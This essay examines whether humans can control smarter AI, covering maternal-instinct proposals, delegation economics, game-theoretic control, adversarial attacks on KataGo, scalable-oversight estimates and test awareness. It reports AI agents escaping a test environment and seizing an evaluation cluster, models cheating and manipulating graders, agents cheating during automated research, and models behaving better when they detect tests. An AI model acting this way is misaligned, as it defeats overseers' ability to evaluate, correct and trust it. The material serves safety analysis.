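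People also design AI, whereas no animal designed people. Some writers compare humanity now to the animals of the past, which could have prevented factory farming if they had stopped humans from becoming so intelligent or made sure that humans cared about them. People still have that choice with AI, though animals never had it with humans.

The usual reply is that people don't really design modern AI. They search through many possible programs and keep one that performs well in training, without knowing how it works. In this respect developers are more like Belyaev than like watchmakers. Belyaev bred tame foxes without understanding their brains, so not knowing how a system works doesn't by itself rule out shaping its behavior. But an AI system might work out what its developers are testing for and behave well only until it is released, which his foxes could not do.

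### Building in a maternal instinct

A baby's crying works because its mother has maternal instincts, and Hinton proposes giving AI similar instincts. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to TechCentral.ie (2026), because people can't fire their mother as they could an assistant. Hinton told the Las Vegas conference that most systems with this instinct would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die.

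*Entrepreneur* reported that he didn't know how to carry out the idea technically. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really."

TechCentral.ie objects that the maternal metaphor takes the place of an engineering answer that nobody has, and cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal instincts depend on human chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. Thagard's point rules out copying the instinct directly, but the same behaviour might be produced in another way, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. For the analogy to carry over, a machine must give lasting priority to somebody else's welfare, and whether one can is an open engineering question.

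Real mothers are also less reliable than the proposal suggests. The London Review of Books, reviewing Hrdy's *Mother Nature*, notes that mothers love their babies passionately but not unconditionally. Another review, *Murderous side of maternal instincts* in Times Higher Education, says that raising a child takes up to 13 million calories. In many pre-technological societies, people thought infanticide was the best choice if a baby would not survive and might endanger its mother. An engineer who copied the maternal instinct faithfully would copy these conditions too. Hinton presumably wants an idealised version, but evolution offers no example of that version working.

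Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, made a first attempt to build something like that proposal in a tiny simulated world. Here the AI starts as the child, a neural network that another network, the mother, teaches to look after people who sometimes get thirsty. The child can bring water, replace poisoned water, or earn reward by working on its own task. If the child proposes a harmful action, the mother's choice replaces it. The child also learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by the harm that would follow even if the child acted as well as possible afterwards.

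Once the mother has gone, the child may choose only actions that score at least ½, or the best available if none does. Suppose someone is thirsty, the water is poisoned and there are two steps left. Giving them the water would poison them. If the child works on its own task first, it won't have time to help safely, so that scores 0.2. The child must therefore replace the water.

The rule is a veto, so no reward can override it. Balogh proves that if the child instead multiplied its reward by the score, a large enough reward would override the score. In the experiments, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after further learning.

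The experiment also revealed a hazard for teachers. When a mother network learned only from the child's current actions, its error appeared to be one in a million, but over all possible situations it was 13 to 27%. Including actions the child had not chosen fixed this, which was feasible because the world was small enough to check completely.

Balogh's mechanism is closer to an effective external restraint than to an instinct. Its guarantees apply only while the veto and the rules for updating the network stay protected. He did not test a child more capable than its mother, or show in general whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. Hinton's idea depends on that choice, since a superintelligent mother could presumably change her own code.

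*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also casts people as the parents. It predicts that AI systems raised on parenting principles will deceive people less and make better decisions in situations that neither their training nor their rules cover. Developers could test both predictions on today's systems, though good behaviour in a system weaker than its makers would not show how it would behave once it was stronger than them.

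Even a perfect maternal instinct in a machine would not give people control over it, because mothers make decisions for their children, such as when they go to bed. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) discusses the work of Brian Christian, who stresses that good carers often act against what someone wants in the moment for that person's own good. A machine that did this well might keep people safe and happy while overruling them whenever it saw fit. They could not change its goal later.

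Rousse adds that a poor carer could do harm by being too helpful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that people might forget how to run their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks they could also lose the habit of caring about anything if machines settled every uncertainty for them and always picked the best option. Parents normally avoid this by raising children to leave home. The humans in Hinton's analogy would never grow up to match their machine mother, so she would have to judge how much to let them do by themselves, even if they did it badly.

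### Asking no more of AI than of people and dogs

Minai also draws on living things, but asks less of AI than Hinton does. He thinks perfect alignment is impossible in principle, because the qualities that make an agent useful, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, also enable it to deceive and disobey. A robot waiter that needed approval for everything would be worse than useless. He therefore proposes "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone affected finds "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal". People already hold well-behaved adults and trained animals to this standard, and he thinks they should expect no more of AI.

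Minai bases his method on the same comparison. Developers now usually train a powerful model first and teach it how to behave afterwards, which he likens to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values from the beginning and in stages, as parents do with children and owners with puppies, so that those values become part of the agent's character. He would also give AI more animal-like drives and ways of processing information, so that people and machines could understand each other better.

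The training proposal is reasonable whether or not one accepts the standard, but the standard is too low for AI because it relies on the limited harm that dogs and people do when they occasionally misbehave. A dog that behaves well almost all the time may bite one person in its life. A system that makes 100 million decisions a day and gets one in a million badly wrong makes 100 bad decisions every day. If its copies share a fault, they may also all fail together. Well-behaved adults also live among other adults of about the same strength, who can lock them up if they misbehave. Minai himself warns that if AI becomes much more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to constrain its attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

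## Whether authority and rules keep the less capable party in control

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, argued that people will direct AI systems however intelligent the systems become. He wrote that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate. Baboons and wolves have that wish because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans are clever but lack it. He argued that the cleverest people don't set the agenda among humans either. Politicians and business leaders often have smarter staff, but the leaders still make the decisions, and most of the staff don't want the leaders' jobs. LeCun expects people to design AI to be like such staff.

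He is right that authority doesn't have to go to the more intelligent party. But as critics soon replied, his argument assumes that the staff don't want the leader's place, or anything else they could get only by taking it. When a conflict arises, their jobs put them in a good position to take over. The Frankish kings of the early eighth century left the government to officials called mayors of the palace. When one king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty and governed until his own death four years later. In 751 his son Pepin deposed the last king of the old dynasty and took the crown.

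LeCun would say that people can design machines that don't behave like Pepin, but he gave no method. Three years later, nobody seems to have a reliable one. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He helped invent one of the main training methods, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. He says in his lectures that penalising the cheating sometimes taught models to cheat more cleverly. This evidence is about present methods, and better ones may turn up.

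Even if authority and rules keep the less capable party in control, and no machine ever tries to take its owner's place, it is unclear how much the owner would decide.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. A country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions. LeCun's leaders therefore have less real authority than their titles suggest.

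In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (she) hires an agent (he) to find a project and carry it out. At least three projects are possible. They look alike at first, and some are so bad that nobody would pick a project blindly. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. If she learns this, she picks her favourite. If only he does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither does, no project goes ahead. The last column assumes that E is 10% and e is 90%.

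| Who knows what the projects are worth | Result | Probability | E = 0.1, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | Her favourite | E | 10% |
| Only the agent | His favourite | (1 − E)·e | 81% |
| Neither | No project | (1 − E)·(1 − e) | 9% |

She may overrule him whenever she likes, and yet his choice goes through eight times as often as hers.

How much she loses by this depends on the congruence parameter α. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the same project is best for both of them. If her favourite project is worth B to her, she can expect

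E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

before subtracting the effort she spends on finding out. With the numbers above, this comes to 0.83B if α is 0.9, 0.51B if α is 0.5, and 0.18B if α is 0.1. The agent makes 81% of the decisions in each case. Congruence makes his decisions better for her without making them hers.

It also affects how much she checks. A small increase in E gains her (1 − αe)·B times that increase. With α at 0.9, 1 − αe is 0.55 when the agent finds out half the time and only 0.19 when he finds out 90% of the time. A sensible principal therefore checks less as her agent becomes more capable or more agreeable. The investor whose program has done well for years has less reason each month to read its proposals, so she can lose real authority without being lazy.

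In the model, she approves proposals she hasn't examined because even the agent's favourite project benefits her on average. If nine proposals in ten gained her 1 and the tenth lost her 20, she would lose 1.1 on average and should reject everything she doesn't understand. Her formal authority would then protect her, but the agent would be of little use to her. Aghion and Tirole mention a middle course in a footnote. If the agent can give her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve any project until he proves that it isn't the disastrous one. He still chooses among the rest. This is a good rule for supervising an AI system wherever such proof exists, but the system's assurance alone wouldn't be enough.

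The agent may not want her to understand the projects, either. A second parameter, β, is the share of his best possible benefit he can expect if she chooses her favourite. He expects that share when she is informed and gets the full benefit with probability e when she isn't, so he gains from informing her only if β is greater than e. An agent who finds the best project 90% of the time would rather she stayed ignorant unless her choices suit him at least 90% as well as his own. The more capable he is, the closer their interests have to be before he has a reason to inform her.

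An agent with real authority can still be under control. If α is 1 because he asks what she wants and acts on the answer, he resembles the obedient chauffeur. But the formula gives the same result for an agent who happens to like the same projects she does.

### When there is little time to check

In another version of the model, the principal can start investigating only after the agent makes his proposal, and the project earns nothing while she investigates. Suppose that each day she has a one in ten chance of working out which project is best, and that the agent's choice is worth three-quarters as much to her as the best one. Ignoring interest, if the opportunity lasts 90 days, she should investigate for up to 60 days before giving up and approving his choice. If it lasts 30 days or less, she should approve his choice at once. So if an AI system trades on opportunities that last a few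 seconds, an owner who wants the profit will not review its trades beforehand.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, imagines a much larger gap in speed. He asks readers to imagine being a new AI, loyal to its creator's will, whose creator is a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and the AI can ask it one question a week. The AI has to make most decisions by its own judgement, and Aguirre thinks the fern isn't really in control, even though nobody is disobeying it.

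*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, puts a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws require it to do what the fern wants, and Aguirre wonders how long it would be before somebody rewrote them. He compares using each generation of AI to control the next to a chain in which the fern charms a six-year-old into looking after it, she writes instructions for a slightly older child, and so on up to the chief executive. Every step may seem to work, but General Motors ends up doing what the fern wants only as far as the people running it happen to care about children and ferns.

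The fern is an unfair stand-in for a human owner because it can't put any wishes into words or tell whether the company has carried them out. A person can answer the weekly question and notice if her money is gone. Aguirre's other example, in *Control Inversion* (2025), changes little except the speed. A chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her growing company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company operates for 400, and its financial year passes in about a week of her time.

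In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how well-meaning employees who can't keep waiting for her find bureaucratic ways to route around her until the company can run without her. One can imagine them listing decisions too small to bother her with, then letting a deputy sign in her absence, and then lengthening the list, all without anyone rebelling. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, finds the example quite persuasive. The ratio is reasonable by the industry's own forecasts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects powerful models to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down.

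### Coarse goals and slow review

The slow executive may still be able to keep control, depending on how fast the things she cares about can go irreversibly wrong. If she spends an hour writing an order to leave the car business, the company waits about two days for it, and real companies wait longer than that for their boards. She cannot follow the thousands of decisions the company makes while she has lunch, but she may not need to if she can keep a few coarse quantities, such as debt and profit, where she wants them.

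*Control Inversion* sets a higher standard, under which people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow executive fails the first requirement, but people can often control what they don't understand. It matters much more whether she can modify the company's goals, and slowness alone doesn't prevent her from doing so.

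Contingent delegation, as Aghion and Tirole call it, is an arrangement that suits the principal. The agent starts projects without asking, and the principal reviews them later and can stop them at some cost. If stopping a project costs her 5, she will let it run when it loses her 2 and end it when it loses her 20. Unlike someone who rubber-stamps projects, she knows what she is letting pass. Impeachment works similarly in politics, since it is too burdensome to use over small disagreements. A superior can also build a reputation for overruling people only in important matters.

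Slow review fails when the damage is done before the review takes place. If the company can go bankrupt in three months of its own time, it can do so in less than two days of hers, and a weekly review would come too late, as review did for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. She can prevent this with a rule, made in advance, that no irreversible step goes ahead until she has answered. On those steps, the company's speed gives it no advantage. If a company year includes three such steps and she thinks about each for an hour, the company loses about six days. If it includes a hundred, the company loses about 200 days and has little time for anything else.

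She also depends on the company to tell her which steps can't be undone, and an agent with different interests may prefer to keep her uninformed. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* considers a company whose AI systems can do almost everything. If human involvement only slows such a company down, competition gives its managers and owners a powerful incentive to withdraw. A rule that bound all the competitors would remove much of this incentive, but somebody would have to enforce it against companies run by systems cleverer than the regulator.

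### A rule that holds against any opponent

A result from game theory shows that a very simple rule can hold against a much cleverer opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players play many rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that she can do this with a strategy that depends only on what happened in the previous round. Strategies that force such a relation are called zero-determinant, after a step in the proof. Some of them set the opponent's average score outright. Suppose Nora plays by the following rule against Otto, who is far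 more intelligent than she is.

| Previous round | Otto's score in it | Chance that Nora cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 2/3 |
| Nora cooperated, Otto defected | 5 | 0 |
| Nora defected, Otto cooperated | 0 | 2/3 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1/3 |

Over a long game, Otto averages 2 points a round whatever he does. If he always defects, Nora never cooperates twice running, and after a round in which both defected she cooperates a third of the time. If c is the share of rounds in which she cooperates, then

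c = (1 − c)/3, so c = 1/4

Otto gets 5 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest, which averages 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in two-thirds of the rounds whatever she did before. He then gets 3 in two-thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which also averages 2.

The table comes from a single formula. Start with 1 if Nora has just cooperated and 0 if she has just defected, and add

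(2 − Otto's score)/3

After a round in which both cooperated, for example, this gives 1 + (2 − 3)/3 = 2/3. Nora becomes less likely to cooperate whenever Otto gets more than 2, and more likely to whenever he gets less. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so these changes can't keep adding up in one direction, and his gains above 2 must almost completely cancel his losses below it. After N rounds, his expected average is within 3/N of 2, or within 0.01 after 300 rounds.

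Nora's rule is a feedback loop that works like a thermostat for Otto's score. She doesn't have to understand him or predict his moves. Seeing each of her moves before he makes his own doesn't help him. If he always does the opposite, she cooperates in two-fifths of the rounds, and he gets 5 in those and 0 in the others, so he still averages 2. To escape, he would have to know, before making his current move, the result of the random draw that decides her next one. She therefore has to keep her source of randomness out of his reach.

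This is control by the four tests. Nora can choose any target from 1 to 3 by changing her probabilities, she keeps Otto there whether he blunders or resists, and she can switch targets mid-game. A few lines of code could do all of this. The argument from prediction is therefore wrong about this game.

However, Nora controls only Otto's average score, not her own. Hers depends on what he does, and can be anything from 0.75, if he always defects, to 3.67, if he always cooperates. Since he averages 2 in any case, he has no selfish reason to prefer one of these outcomes to another. If he dislikes her, he can hold her at 0.75, which is worse than the 1 she could guarantee herself by always defecting.

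### How people responded to extortion

Nora can give Otto a reason to help her by using a strategy that game theorists call extortion, which links his score to hers. Both can get 1 by always defecting, so anything above 1 is surplus. If she cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after the same four outcomes, her surplus is always three times his. Otto does best by always cooperating, which gives him 1.91 and her 3.73. If he never cooperates, both end up with 1.

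In theory, an opponent who cares only about his own score will give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski tested this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014) by having people play against either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate strategies outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous ones, a result that *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) also describes. People punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, although this lowered their own earnings too. The extortionate strategies enforced the ratio between the scores without making people produce the surplus.

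A later experiment had a different result. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) paired people with a computer for many rounds, and the extortionate program earned more than the generous one. People cooperated about equally often with both, and more often as the game went on, apparently because they learned that cooperating earned them more. Perhaps people resist extortion less once resisting has cost them money for long enough, though the experiments may have differed in other ways that mattered. A machine built only to maximize its score might give in sooner than people do. But if it predicted that Nora would give up the rule under pressure, it could refuse to cooperate until she did, so she would need to be as firmly committed as David was in Chicken.

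Extortion also works less well among many players. When two players both use the rule above, each demands three times the other's surplus, so neither gets any. *The Art of War* cites Adami and Hintze's finding that zero-determinant strategies generally do not last in evolving populations, though they can be effective if players can recognise whom they are facing. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated the evolution of 164 strategies. Those with long memories and sophisticated behaviour outperformed many that do well against a single opponent. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found that none did well in every setting. A company that used a rule like Nora's to fix its AI supplier's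 return might fully control that return and still lose its customers to a company that cooperated.

### Leaving or changing the game

Nora can hold Otto's average at 2 only while he keeps playing for the same payoffs. If somebody else offers him 3 a round, he can leave. If he can change the payoff table so that he gets 4 instead of 1 when both defect, he can average 4.25 by always defecting. Nora would still be following the same rule, and if she didn't know about the change, she would believe she was still holding his average at 2.

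Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found that the power to end a relationship can lead ordinary people to extort others. In their experiment, one randomly chosen member of each group could replace another member after every ten rounds. Almost half of the people with this power began to exploit the others, who mostly went along with it. The people with this power were no cleverer than the rest of their group, but only they could replace a partner.

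A boss has a similar advantage over clever staff. If she dismisses an employee, the bank will refuse his signature and the guard won't let him in. LeCun's leaders can rely on banks and guards without thinking about them. Even the fern's bylaw might restrain General Motors for some time if a court appointed a guardian to speak for the fern and cancelled any contract that broke the bylaw. The restraint would be imperfect, because large companies find loopholes and lobby to change the law. But the judge would not need to be cleverer than the company, provided the company couldn't replace the judge. That condition would be harder to meet if courts, banks and guards came to rely on the AI systems they were supposed to restrain.

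AI systems have already interfered with the systems used to evaluate them. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, according to the introduction to Christiano's lectures. A rule like Nora's can fix an agent's average score only while the agent cannot access the machine that records the score.

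## What access to a system's insides gives its makers

Nora can hold Otto's average at 2 without knowing how he thinks, but she would have to play a different game with him to find out what he would do in it. A company that makes an AI system can first try the new game on a copy of the system, then retrain or switch off the original if it dislikes the result. This inside access might let people predict and direct a system more intelligent than they are.

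### A copy as a forecast

A trained AI system is a program with a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Two copies with the same weights, input and random draws give the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A company can therefore find out how its system will answer a request by giving the request to a copy first. A junior employee could do this, just as a clerk could predict a chess program's moves by following its instructions.

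This is a predictive advantage that doesn't depend on the junior's intelligence. But the copy shows only what the system will do, not what will happen as a result. If the system proposes a new drug, the copy will propose the same one, and the company will still have to find out whether the drug is poisonous.

The copy also needs the same input. The investor's program talks with her, and her replies depend on the news and on her mood, so the company can't rehearse next month's conversation. It can only stage conversations like it. Suppose it stages 3,000 and the program misbehaves in none of them. If the program misbehaved in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

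0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

so the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. A program that has a million conversations a day could still misbehave hundreds of times a day. The calculation also assumes that the staged conversations are a fair sample of the real ones and that the program treats both alike.

The investor herself has no copy and can't stage anything. Inside access gives an advantage to whoever holds the weights, usually one company. If the company publishes them, everyone gets the advantage, including people who want the system to misbehave.

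### Belrose and Pope's case

At the end of 2023, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *AI is easy to control*, an essay whose argument relied largely on makers' access to a system's insides. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay's main passages and disputes them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI system with bringing up a child. Parents can't adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most children still turn out reasonably well. AI developers can adjust every connection in a system, decide everything it sees, and wipe its memory before repeating an experiment so that it can't adapt to the experimenter. They argue that if parents' crude tools work on children, developers' much better tools should work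 on AI. Each generation of controllable systems could then help control the next, even once the systems exceed human ability.

Developers adjust the connections by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the system's error, and move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. For example, suppose a system has two weights, w1 and w2, and turns an input (x1, x2) into the output w1·x1 + w2·x2. An output of 0 is harmless and any other output does harm. The weights start at 3 and 1, and the trainer tests only the input (1, 2). With a typical rule, each step changes the weights as follows:

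w1 ← w1 − 0.1 · output · 1

w2 ← w2 − 0.1 · output · 2

| Steps of training | w1 | w2 | Output for (1, 2), tested | Output for (2, −1), never tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Very many | 2 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

This tool is powerful because it lets the trainer remove the fault without knowing what either weight means. But the other fault is unchanged, because she never tested for it.

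Belrose and Pope argue that training would break up a secret plan to kill people, because the plan's circuitry could be used to improve performance instead. Something similar can happen in the example, since engineers often add a slight pull on every weight towards zero, which would gradually shrink the untested output. But the pull removes only what contributes nothing to the score. If a system behaved well in training because it planned to misbehave later, the plan would help earn its good score, and training might well preserve it.

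### What the critics accepted

Byrnes accepts that developers can view and change every weight in a model, which nobody can do even for a mouse's brain, but he denies that this amounts to understanding. It might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana", whereas aircraft designers could soon explain why a plane pitches to the left. People can still shape behaviour without such understanding, as Belyaev's fox-breeding experiment showed.

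Byrnes's better objection concerns systems that keep learning while they work. The language models of 2023 had fixed weights after release, so a test on a copy stayed valid. A system that learned on the job would differ from the tested version after reading a single newspaper. Belrose replied that developers could include such learning in their experiments and could return the system to an earlier state. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that someone who had studied his mind for a year would still predict him fairly well after he read one newspaper. Byrnes granted this, but he was thinking of years of learning in jobs that no test had covered. He compared such a system to a company founder, who must keep learning new skills. Its makers could still retest it every month, though they would have to keep thinking of new tests.

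Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's post, agreed with Belrose and Pope about the advantages of inside access but worried about what developers would use it to reinforce. People reward answers that look good to them, so if a system learns to make subtle errors that please its graders, gradient descent will strengthen those errors as efficiently as it strengthens anything else. The central problem in the dispute is that a company can have perfect access to the weights and still not know which outputs to correct, just as a supervisor can have the power to block any plan without knowing which plans are bad.

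Ryan Greenblatt questioned the chain of generations, which works if each generation can make the next share its aims but may fail if each can only put the next to work while keeping it from doing catastrophic damage. A system restrained in this way might wait for a task that nobody can check.

Belrose and Pope also disagreed with Marks about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers forbade. Belrose and Pope count jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI, because the user gets the system to do what she wants. Marks answered that the developers tried to make a model that nobody could talk into breaking their rules, and failed. Both descriptions are correct, since a jailbreak gives the user influence that the developer loses. But if anyone with a clever prompt can redirect a system, its makers fail the test of opposition, even when the system itself does not resist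 them.

### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

Belrose also worked on experiments that show how useful a copy of a system is. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could also query the copy for its move in any position and use the results to plan ahead, but it had no access to KataGo's weights.

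The first adversary was trained with less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by leading KataGo to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

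Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat this adversary easily, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

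This is a clear counterexample to premise 2 of the argument from prediction. The adversary was a much weaker player than KataGo, but it had practised against a copy of KataGo, and KataGo had never practised against it. The adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs, which it had no copies of to practise against. A copy of one system can still help against others if a person works out why the adversary's strategy succeeds. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by other people, and also beat a different superhuman program.

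KataGo's makers, who had more access than the attackers, then tried to repair it. They began a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training of its own, it won 47% of its games against the repaired program when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, including a later version of this one. That version never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won 92% of games after further training that used 8% as much computation as the defence had. In the second repair, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81%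 of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and the ring trick beat that too.

A novice can easily learn to avoid the trick. Inside access gave the attackers a reliable way to find a superhuman system's mistakes, but the defenders couldn't reliably remove one, even after they knew exactly what it was. The repairs made attacks harder, at least when KataGo looked far ahead, and Wang and colleagues think that much more such training might make attacks impractical. The defenders' difficulty matters more than the attackers' success for anyone who hopes to control an AI system by retraining it.

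Beating KataGo also falls short of controlling it. The adversary can repeatedly make KataGo lose, even though KataGo plays to win. But it can't make KataGo play well, explain a position or train a student, and it would need new training to pursue a different result. Its success also depends on playing a fixed version of KataGo, which can't learn from its defeats. Most people want a superhuman system to do something useful, which they can't achieve just by knowing how to make it blunder.

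### Oversight as the gap grows

If people can't judge a system's work themselves, they might have a slightly weaker system judge it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed. They treated oversight as a contest between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it, and gave both Elo ratings, like those of chess players. With G for the guard's rating and H for the opponent's, the guard's chance of winning is

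p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They had language models play four such games. In Mafia, five villagers look for a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a fault that another model planted in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates. For each game, they fitted a line relating a model's skill to its general ability. They took the ability scores from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A gap of 400 points on that scale means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

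Engels and colleagues then calculated what happens when a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, as in Belrose and Pope's chain of generations. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours the guard so much that it has an even chance against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single step. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If the game favours neither side, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed only 6% of the time. So a chain helps when the game favours the guard, but lowers the chance of success when it favours neither side.

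With the best number of steps for each game, these were the estimated chances of success at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it sounds, since a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. All the rates generally fall as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues also point out that oversight has to work repeatedly. If each round failed 10% of the time and any failure was permanent, the chance of still being in control would be below half after seven rounds.

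These estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, that the steps are independent, and that the models played villains only because they were instructed to. In Backdoor Code, the more capable models won more often because their sabotaged programs were more likely to run, not because they hid their faults better. The guards saw only what their opponents said or wrote, and couldn't copy an opponent, test it a thousand times or retrain it. So the rates are a rough guide to oversight without most of the benefits of inside access, and a company that used those benefits might do better.

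### AI systems that repair other AI systems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a case in which retraining worked well. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small open model, and checked its score before trying again.

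The score combined three to five tests of the same fault. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If it closed none of the gap on the second test, it would score 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the fault on only one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

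For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150.

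This supports Belrose and Pope on an important point, since people chose the tests and the agents found the fixes without anyone having to understand how the faults arose in the weights. It also supports Greenblatt's 2023 hope that AI systems of about human ability could speed up safety research. He was somewhat optimistic that the speed-up would be enough if people could also get a delay of one to three years at a critical point.

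But in the main experiments the stronger system repaired a much weaker one, the reverse of what people would need to do with a superintelligence. In a smaller trial that came closer to that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples and brought its scores on the ten faults near those of the released model. Chen and colleagues also picked faults that researchers already knew how to measure, so they avoided the problem Marks had raised.

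The agents also needed supervision. Monitoring caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. The monitor that approved the agents' code was itself an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the 2.4% figure doesn't show how much cheating it missed.

### When a system recognises a test

A clean record in 3,000 staged conversations means little if the system can tell that they are staged. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested and behaved better when they did. Wiping a system's memory between tests doesn't prevent this, because the system can still pick up on clues in the test itself.

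Developers can partly get round the problem by replaying real cases. If a company gives a copy of the system the exact words that a customer typed last week, nothing in those words marks them as a test. This works best when the copy only has to give a single answer. Once it starts sending emails or buying shares, somebody has to invent the replies, which may reveal that it is being tested.

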